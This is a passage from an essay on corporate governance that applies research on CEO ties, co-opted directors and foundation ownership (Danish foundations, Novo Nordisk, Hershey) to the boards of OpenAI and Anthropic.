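Less visible ties may matter too. Balsam, Kwack and Lee (2017), in *Network connections, CEO compensation and involuntary turnover*, found that chief executives were paid more when a director was a friend of a friend, but not when the two were directly connected. They suggest that directors with obvious ties are careful about pay because they fear public outrage. Chief executives with either kind of tie were forced out less often. *Does the Rolodex Matter?* also found that chief executives who belonged to the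 same social networks as several directors were less likely to lose their jobs over poor performance. This held after accounting for the chief executive's ability and the possibility that connected directors knew more.

Stricter formal rules can lead companies to use ties that the rules do not cover. Kim's dissertation reports that after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, some companies replaced audit committee members who had business or family ties with people who had social ties to the chief executive. Those companies then manipulated their earnings more than companies that did not make such replacements. Kim and Lu (2016), in *Are Executive Suite Independence and Board Independence Interrelated?*, found that the rules also led to closer connections between chief executives and their own senior managers. This did not happen where the chief executive gained social ties to the independent directors,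 which suggests that one kind of ally may replace the other. Ties are not always harmful, since closer connections among executives were associated with better operating performance at companies that outsiders found hard to learn about.

At an AI company, Hwang and Kim's test would often misclassify expertise as friendship. Almost anyone qualified to judge a new model shares a field of study and an industry with the people who built it. Altman and Taylor, who both studied computer science and worked in software, would probably count as tied even if they had been strangers in 2023. An AI board with enough technical knowledge will therefore probably have more ties to management than an ordinary board. Rules against specific ties, such as recent employment or shared investments, would probably exclude fewer useful people than a ban on all ties.

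### Directors who arrived after the chief executive

Co-opted directors, who joined the board after the current chief executive took office, may feel some loyalty to that person. Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014), in *Co-opted Boards*, measure their share of the board as

Co-option = co-opted directors / all directors

The measure runs from 0 to 1. A second version weights each director by their years on the board, because directors may gain influence with time. Here is an invented board of seven, whose chief executive took office five years ago:

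| Director | Years on the board | Independent | Co-opted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | 5 | No | No |
| Founder who is still an executive | 12 | No | No |
| A | 10 | Yes | No |
| B | 8 | Yes | No |
| C | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| D | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| E | 1 | Yes | Yes |

Three of the seven directors are co-opted, so co-option is 3/7, or 0.43. The weighted version is lower, at (4 + 2 + 1)/42, or 0.17, because the co-opted directors are the newest. If A retires and another independent director takes the seat, co-option rises to 4/7, or 0.57, but the usual measure, the independent share, stays at 5/7.

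Coles and colleagues applied this measure to S&P 1500 companies from 1996 to 2010. On average, 69% of directors were independent, but 47% had joined after the chief executive. When co-option rose from 47% to 79%, the link between poor share returns and forced chief executive departures weakened by almost two-thirds. On a fully co-opted board, it nearly disappeared. The overall share of independent directors made no significant difference to the link. Independent directors who joined before the chief executive strengthened it, while those who joined later behaved much like directors who were not independent. Companies with more co-opted boards also paid their chief executives more and invested more in buildings and equipment.

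The study's weakest point is its definition of a forced departure as any departure before the age of 60, which includes people who left for better jobs. Among companies whose shares had only matched the market, chief executives with more co-opted boards were more likely to leave before 60. One would expect the opposite if co-opted directors protect chief executives, so some of those departures may have been voluntary.

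Coles and colleagues also used the exchanges' new independence rules as a test. Companies without an independent majority complied by adding directors under the sitting chief executive, so independence and co-option rose together. The results still mostly pointed to weaker supervision. Guo and Masulis, however, found that the same rules made dismissals of chief executives more responsive to poor performance. Perhaps the new directors' independence usually outweighed their co-option, especially where an independent nominating committee had chosen them.

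### The co-opted share at OpenAI and Anthropic

Altman became OpenAI's chief executive in March 2019, and Dario Amodei has led Anthropic since it began. In the figures below, Dario and Daniela Amodei count as founding directors, so they are not co-opted.

| Board | Joined after the chief executive | Co-option | Independent directors who were there first |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's nonprofit, just before Altman's dismissal in November 2023 | 1 of 6 | 0.17 | 2 of 6 |
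| OpenAI Group, October 2026 | 7 of 9 | 0.78 | 1 of 9 |
| OpenAI Foundation, October 2026 | 9 of 11 | 0.82 | 1 of 11 |
| Anthropic, October 2026 | 4 of 6 | 0.67 | None |

Helen Toner, who joined in 2021, was the only co-opted director on the board that dismissed Altman, meaning the only one who joined after he became chief executive. D'Angelo and McCauley had joined in 2018. Today D'Angelo is the only director besides Altman who was there before Altman became chief executive. Taylor arrived in 2023, Desmond-Hellmann, Seligman, Nakasone and Kolter in 2024, Ogunlesi in 2025, and Vélez, Vince and Christiano in 2026. If the count starts from Altman's return in November 2023 instead, six or seven of the Group's nine directors are still co-opted, depending on whether Taylor, who joined under the same settlement, counts as arriving after him.

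The measure rose from 0.17 to 0.78, and one would expect a rise after a chief executive defeats his board. One can infer from Coles and colleagues' results that today's board would be slower to remove Altman if the company did badly. The 2023 figure overstates that board's independence from him, because he had been a director since 2015, before D'Angelo and McCauley joined. The measure still fits OpenAI reasonably well, because the Foundation's directors, including Altman, choose new members of both boards.

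The measure fits Anthropic poorly because it treats every director appointed during a chief executive's tenure as influenced by that executive. The Trust or private investors chose the four directors other than the Amodeis, yet all four count as co-opted. If the Trust replaced its directors with critics of Dario Amodei, co-option would not change. If he left, it would fall to zero on his successor's first day, even though the same trustees would still choose the same four directors. Coles and colleagues also found that independent directors who joined before the chief executive were the most effective, but almost no company still led by its founder has any.

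An alternative measure counts only the seats the founders can fill. With all seven seats occupied and the Amodeis still in place, the ordinary measure would be 5/7, or 0.71. Excluding the Trust's four directors would lower it to 1/7, or 0.14, leaving the one seat that the Founder LLC can decide. The lower figure is right if the trustees choose directors entirely on their own judgment. The more they defer to the founders, the closer the true figure is to 0.71. How much Anthropic's leaders influence the trustees' choices is not publicly known.

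### Whether close oversight discourages invention

Directors who spend their time checking managers have less time to advise them. *The Costs of Intense Board Monitoring* (Faleye, Hoitash and Hoitash, 2011) compared American companies by whether most of their independent directors sat on at least two of the three main oversight committees, which deal with audit, pay and nominations. Boards that met this definition of intense monitoring supervised better by several measures. Their chief executives' jobs depended more on results, excess pay was lower and the companies manipulated their earnings less. But these companies also made worse acquisitions and produced less innovation, and the costs seemed to exceed the benefits where innovation mattered most.

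The definition of intense monitoring partly reflects board size. Three committees of three members have nine places. If a board has five independent directors and spreads the places evenly among them, four must sit on two committees, so the board's monitoring counts as intense. A board with nine independent directors can give each of them one place. Small boards may also differ from large ones in many other ways, so the directors' workload may not explain the lower innovation.

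Balsmeier, Fleming and Manso (2017) reached a more favourable result in *Independent Boards and Innovation*, which used the changes in board rules to study companies that moved to an independent majority. Those companies later obtained more patents, and their patents received more citations in total. However, most of the extra citations went to moderately successful patents in familiar, crowded fields. The numbers of highly cited and uncited patents did not change significantly, so the companies seem to have done more of the safer kind of research without finding more breakthroughs.

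The two studies differ on the amount of innovation partly because one examines how much committee work independent directors do and the other examines whether they are a majority. Neither found that stricter oversight produces more breakthroughs. Atanasov and Black's warning about studies of these rule changes also applies to the patent results, and patents don't cover inventions that a company keeps secret.

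If the pattern holds for AI, a more independent board would encourage steady improvements to existing models over risky new methods. A board worried about catastrophic accidents might welcome that caution in product development. But safety research also needs new ideas that may fail, so the same caution there could make the company less safe. This is speculative because neither study looked at safety research. Workload is a more practical concern because several members of OpenAI's safety committee also vote on the Group's board, and directors with more than one oversight role have less time to study any one model.

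### Independent directors at private start-ups

Stock exchange rules don't require private companies to have independent directors, but many start-ups have them. Ewens and Malenko's *Board Dynamics over the Startup Life Cycle* (2020) followed the boards of American start-ups backed by venture capital. Founders typically controlled the first board. At the median company, an independent director joined after the second financing round and held the deciding vote, as neither founders nor investors had a majority. Investors usually controlled the board at later stages.

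Ewens and Malenko interpret this as mediation. Suppose a board has two founders, two investors and one independent director, and the investors want to accept an offer to buy the company but the founders don't. Each side needs the fifth vote, so neither can impose its preference. This arrangement may make founders more willing to accept an investor's money, and investors need not fear that the founders will ignore them. The same pattern could also reflect the advice that independent directors give.

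The data record who sat on each board but not how anyone voted, so they are consistent with mediation but don't show that it happened. The fifth director may also favour one side. For example, venture investors sit on many boards, so a director who hopes for another directorship has a reason to please them.

OpenAI and Anthropic never reached the usual last stage, in which investors control the board, but their independent directors still sometimes have to settle disputes between powerful groups. OpenAI's three-person board of November 2023 was a compromise between Altman and the directors who had dismissed him. This suggests a risk at mission-driven companies that a director who mediates will look for terms that the people negotiating can accept. Founders and investors can bargain for themselves, but the public is represented only if a director takes its side.

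## What companies controlled by foundations show

Most research on boards covers companies whose directors answer to investors seeking a financial return. Companies whose controlling owner has a charitable or public purpose are a closer comparison for OpenAI and Anthropic. Denmark has enough of them for statistical studies, and two well-documented disputes, at Novo Nordisk and Hershey, show how such owners behave under pressure.

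### Danish industrial foundations

An industrial foundation is a nonprofit that holds a controlling interest in an ordinary business. A founder usually creates one by irrevocably donating shares, often because no heir can or wants to take over the company. According to Hansmann and Thomsen (2018), these foundations control a quarter of Denmark's 100 largest companies. Their profits help pay for research and other public purposes, according to Invest in Denmark's *Industrial Foundations*.

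The foundation's board chooses its own members, as the OpenAI Foundation's does. Nobody else can replace them, and their pay does not depend on the company's profits. The foundation votes its shares to elect the company's directors. Its charter usually requires it to keep the company going. It must also preserve its capital, which is largely the company's shares. The Danish Business Authority registers and supervises foundations that control a business, even if they own less than half of it.

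The working paper *Performance Drivers in Foundation Owned Firms II* (2023) gives reasons why companies controlled by foundations might do badly. Directors with little to gain from profits may supervise managers less closely, and a company that cannot freely sell shares may run short of capital. But a patient owner may be an advantage in businesses that need lengthy research or expensive equipment.

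### Survival, borrowing and profits

Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018), in *Industrial foundations as long-term owners*, compared 394 foundation-owned Danish companies with about 50,000 others from 2003 to 2012. These are the simple averages and survival estimates, before any adjustment for differences between the companies:

| | Foundation-owned | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 817 | 38 |
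| Share of assets financed by owners' money instead of debt | 52% | 42% |
| Chance of surviving beyond 40 years | 30% | 10% |
| Executives leaving each year, per 100 companies | 13 | 7 |

Part of the survival gap comes from when founders donate their shares. A typical founder might do so 30 years after starting the company, so businesses that failed before then never joined the foundation-owned group. Thomsen and colleagues therefore also compared companies that had reached age 30. By age 60, 30% of the foundation-owned ones had closed or merged, compared with 80% of the others. This comparison is fairer, but it may still favour foundations if some founders donated their shares after more than 30 years. The same caution applies to Steen Thomsen's statement in Copenhagen Business School's *Industrial foundations live forever* that these foundations live five times longer than other companies.

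The evidence that foundation-owned companies borrow less is stronger. After allowing for size, industry and profitability, Thomsen and colleagues found that equity financed 11 percentage points more of the assets at foundation-owned companies than at other companies. The gap was 8 points among large companies and 6 points when the comparison was with family firms. Low debt helps a company survive a bad year, but a company that avoids both borrowing and selling shares can grow only as fast as its profits allow.

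That study did not test whether foundation-owned companies earn more. *The Governance of Industrial Foundations* (Børsting, Kuhn and colleagues, 2014) summarises earlier research, including Thomsen's, on profits, growth and share returns. On average, foundation-owned companies did as well as other companies or slightly better, and their results varied less from year to year. This is good evidence that a company can prosper under an owner with no personal interest in profit, but weaker evidence that foundations cause the success, because founders may choose this form for companies that already suit it.

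A *Corrigendum* to the 2018 paper disclosed that nine industrial foundations, including the Novo Nordisk Foundation, had funded the research through grants. The grant agreement guaranteed the researchers' scientific freedom.

### Do foundations tolerate failing managers?

After adjusting for the number of executives and other differences between companies, Thomsen and colleagues found that foundation-owned companies lost seven fewer executives a year per 100 companies than other companies did. The table seems to show executives leaving foundation-owned companies more often, but it doesn't account for those companies having more executives.

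Foundation-owned companies usually had seven fewer executive departures per 100 companies than similar companies with other kinds of owner, but they were no more patient after a loss. A loss in one year added 11.2 departures per 100 foundation-owned companies in the next, compared with 2.6 at other companies. That difference of 8.6 exceeded the usual gap, so after a loss, executives were slightly more likely to leave a foundation-owned company. Among large companies, however, the difference between the two increases was not statistically significant.

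Børsting and colleagues reached a similar result with a different method. At companies with at least 100 employees, foundation ownership lowered the odds of an executive leaving in a given year by about 20%. A loss more than doubled those odds, and the increase was no smaller at foundation-owned companies. Directors were also about 20% less likely to leave foundation-owned companies. Some evidence suggested that foundations were slower to replace directors after a loss, but it disappeared when the researchers used the previous year's loss instead of the current year's.

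Foundations therefore do not seem to protect managers who lose money, which answers one common worry about owners without a profit motive. Neither study separates forced departures from voluntary ones, and both count all top executives, although most of the companies have only one. A loss is also a crude sign of failure, because a company can fall far behind its rivals while still making money, as Novo Nordisk did.

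### Novo Nordisk in 2025

Novo Nordisk makes the diabetes drug Ozempic and the weight-loss drug Wegovy. According to the Novo Nordisk Foundation (2025), the foundation owns just over a quarter of the company's shares. These shares carry extra votes, so the foundation holds more than 70% of the total vote.

Demand for weight-loss drugs briefly made Novo Nordisk the most valuable company in Europe. It then lost ground to its American rival Eli Lilly and to sellers of copycat drugs. *Novo chairman to step down in board rift over pace of change* (Hipwell and Parker, 2025) reported that by October 2025 Novo's shares had fallen 56% in a year.

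Lars Rebien Sørensen, the foundation's chair and Novo Nordisk's chief executive from 2000 to 2016, joined the company's board in May 2025, according to Nordic Life Science's *Lars Rebien Sørensen joins the board of directors of Novo Nordisk* (2025). He was at first only an observer. In August, Mike Doustdar replaced Lars Fruergaard Jørgensen as chief executive and soon planned to cut 11% of the workforce. The company's board appointed Doustdar, and the foundation said it fully supported the choice.

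The foundation and the board then disagreed about how much the board's membership should change. In Novo Nordisk's (2025) announcement on 21 October, chair Helge Lund said the directors had proposed adding a few people with new skills "while also maintaining continuity". The foundation wanted a much larger change. Lund wrote that "it has not been possible to reach a common understanding", and that the directors had taken into account the foundation's majority of the votes. He, the vice chair and five other independent directors decided not to stand for election.

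Sørensen told analysts that the board had been too slow to recognise changes in the American market and to make managers respond. He said the disagreement was "a matter of speed and scope". He also blamed the directors for letting the company expand too much while growth slowed, and called this "a huge failure". The foundation did not want to wait for the annual meeting in March 2026.

Kasim Kutay was the only director elected by shareholders who stayed. He ran Novo Holdings, the foundation's investment company, and Novo Nordisk did not class him as independent. Four directors elected by employees also stayed. On 14 November, shareholders elected Sørensen as chair, Cees de Jong as vice chair and two other new directors (Novo Nordisk, 2025). A fifth candidate, the scientist Mikael Dolsten, had dropped out. The foundation left the new board to find two more candidates for March, as Novo Nordisk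 (2025) had announced before the meeting.

A foundation with enough votes can evidently support the removal of a chief executive and then replace the independent directors who appointed the successor. The directors' independence from management did not protect them from the owner, which did not have to defeat them in a vote because they knew they would lose.

It is harder to judge whether the foundation was right. The fall in the share price supports Sørensen's complaint that the board reacted too late. But he had chaired the foundation since 2018, and it had the power to change the board throughout the period he criticised. The shares fell another 2.4% on the day of the announcement, but that drop is too small to settle the question, especially since it isn't adjusted for the market.

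Sørensen kept his post at the foundation when he became chair of the company, so he now leads both the owner's board and the board it is meant to oversee. The foundation intends this to last two or three years, while he finds his own successor and helps the new managers restore growth. He gave up the chair of Novo Holdings to Lars Green, another member of the foundation's board.

The departing executives' next jobs suggest that these companies draw their leaders from a small group. In October 2026 the drug company Lundbeck announced that Jørgensen would become its chair, a job he is expected to start in 2027 (Jæger, *Tidligere Novo-direktør lander ny post*, 2026). A month later the Lundbeck Foundation, which owns a significant stake in Lundbeck, chose Novo Nordisk's outgoing finance chief, Karsten Munk Knudsen, as its chief executive (B.T., *Afgående Novo-direktør skal lede Lundbeckfonden*,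 2026). Green was on Lundbeck's board when he took over at Novo Holdings. Directors may find it easier to part with a chief executive who has a good chance of another senior job. Such prospects also mean that people who are formally independent of one another may expect to work together again.

### Hershey in 2002

Milton Hershey, the chocolate maker, founded a boarding school for orphans in 1909 and later gave its trust nearly all his wealth. By 2002 the Milton Hershey School Trust owned about a third of the Hershey company and held 77% of its votes. US tax law restricts how much of a business most private foundations may own, but this trust is exempt.

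Hershey shares made up 57% of the trust's assets, so a bad year for the company could hurt the school. The trustees decided to sell control of the company and spread the money across other investments. The state attorney general's office had reportedly urged them to diversify a few months earlier.

*Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (Klick and Sitkoff, 2008) reconstructs what followed almost day by day. The plan became public on 25 July 2002, and Hershey's shares rose from $62.50 to $78.30. The company's workers and neighbours feared factory closures and began a campaign called "Derail the Sale". Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, who was running for governor, went to court to stop the sale.

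The two sides disagreed about whom the trust existed to serve. Fisher argued that the ultimate beneficiary of any charitable trust is the public, which here included the people who would lose their jobs. The trustees answered that the public benefits when a trust achieves its stated purpose, and that Hershey's deed named only the school. On 4 September a judge temporarily blocked the sale. He expected a buyer to cut jobs and noted that the trust's income had always covered the school's costs.

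Two weeks later the trustees met to consider the bids. The chewing-gum maker Wrigley offered $12.5 billion, about $89 a share, and promised to keep the local factories open. The trustees rejected the offer by ten votes to seven. A local campaigner told the New York Times, "Our cash cow is safe". The shares closed at $65 the day after the vote.

In an event study, Klick and Sitkoff found an abnormal return of over 25% when the planned sale became public and nearly −12% when the trustees abandoned it. They estimate that blocking the sale cost shareholders a total of about $2.7 billion. The trust's share of that loss was about $850 million, which is 15% of the trust's value and roughly $62,000 per company employee.

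The direction of these effects is convincing, but the total is less certain. Wrigley's offer implies about 140 million shares, so the fall on the day after the vote was worth only about $1.2 billion. Investors had already begun to doubt the sale, so that day's fall would understate the total. The study also covers only one company, though Klick and Sitkoff ran extra tests to address this.

Klick and Sitkoff conclude that the $2.7 billion was a loss to society, but how much of it was is also debatable. Part of the shareholders' gain from a sale would have come from workers if the buyer paid more because it planned to dismiss them, or from the buyer's own shareholders if it overpaid. The estimate is a better measure of what the trust lost, though the judge had a point that the school did not urgently need the money, since its income exceeded its spending. The school could still have used the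 money to take more children.

Ten of the 17 trustees soon left, including all seven who had voted to continue with the sale. Pennsylvania passed a law requiring charitable trustees to consider how their investment decisions affect the local economy. If the attorney general challenges the sale of a controlling stake like Hershey's, the trustees must now prove the sale is necessary. Fisher, who had advertised that he saved more than 6,000 jobs, lost the election.

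The protection for workers did not last. In 2007 Hershey announced layoffs, factory closures and a new plant in Mexico. Its chief executive resigned soon afterwards, and the trust replaced several of the company's directors.

A public supervisor can therefore be active and still defend something other than the charity's stated purpose, as Fisher did when he protected local jobs at the expense of the school. The attorneys general who supervise the OpenAI Foundation are also elected, and their states have an interest in OpenAI's jobs and taxes. The foundation is meant to benefit humanity, but most people cannot vote in either state, whereas the people of Hershey could vote in Pennsylvania.

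### How AI companies differ

Novo Nordisk and Hershey had established products and could fund much of their growth from profits. Thomsen and colleagues think foundation ownership suits companies like that. Frontier AI companies depend on enormous amounts of outside money, so an owner that alarms investors risks losing the next funding round as well as lowering the share price.

The financial stakes also differ, though not in every case. The foundations behind Novo Nordisk and Hershey owned a quarter to a third of the shares, and the OpenAI Foundation's stake is in or near that range. All three lose a great deal when their company does badly, which gives them a reason to replace weak managers. The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake. They may find it easier to accept lower profits for the sake of the mission, but they have less reason to act quickly when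 the business is failing.

Replacing managers is also easier at a drug or chocolate company than at an AI company. Novo Nordisk had about 78,400 employees, and its patents, factories and customers stayed when Jørgensen left. There was no sign that its scientists would follow him to a competitor such as Eli Lilly. The foundation could focus on whether a new leader and board would do better, whereas OpenAI's directors in 2023 also had to consider whether the staff would leave.

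The Danish foundations operate under settled law and a specialised regulator. American charitable trusts rest on centuries of law, yet most legal experts quoted in the press expected the Hershey injunction to fail on appeal, and the appeal court upheld it four to one. The outcome of a dispute over OpenAI's or Anthropic's newer arrangements would be even harder to predict.

The biggest difference is the owner's purpose. A Danish foundation's charter usually makes it responsible for helping the company survive and grow, so its purpose is mostly compatible with the company's success. Novo Nordisk's foundation acted because the company was growing too slowly. OpenAI's and Anthropic's missions might require an owner to hold back a company that is growing very fast, and neither the Danish studies nor these two cases tested whether a foundation would do that.
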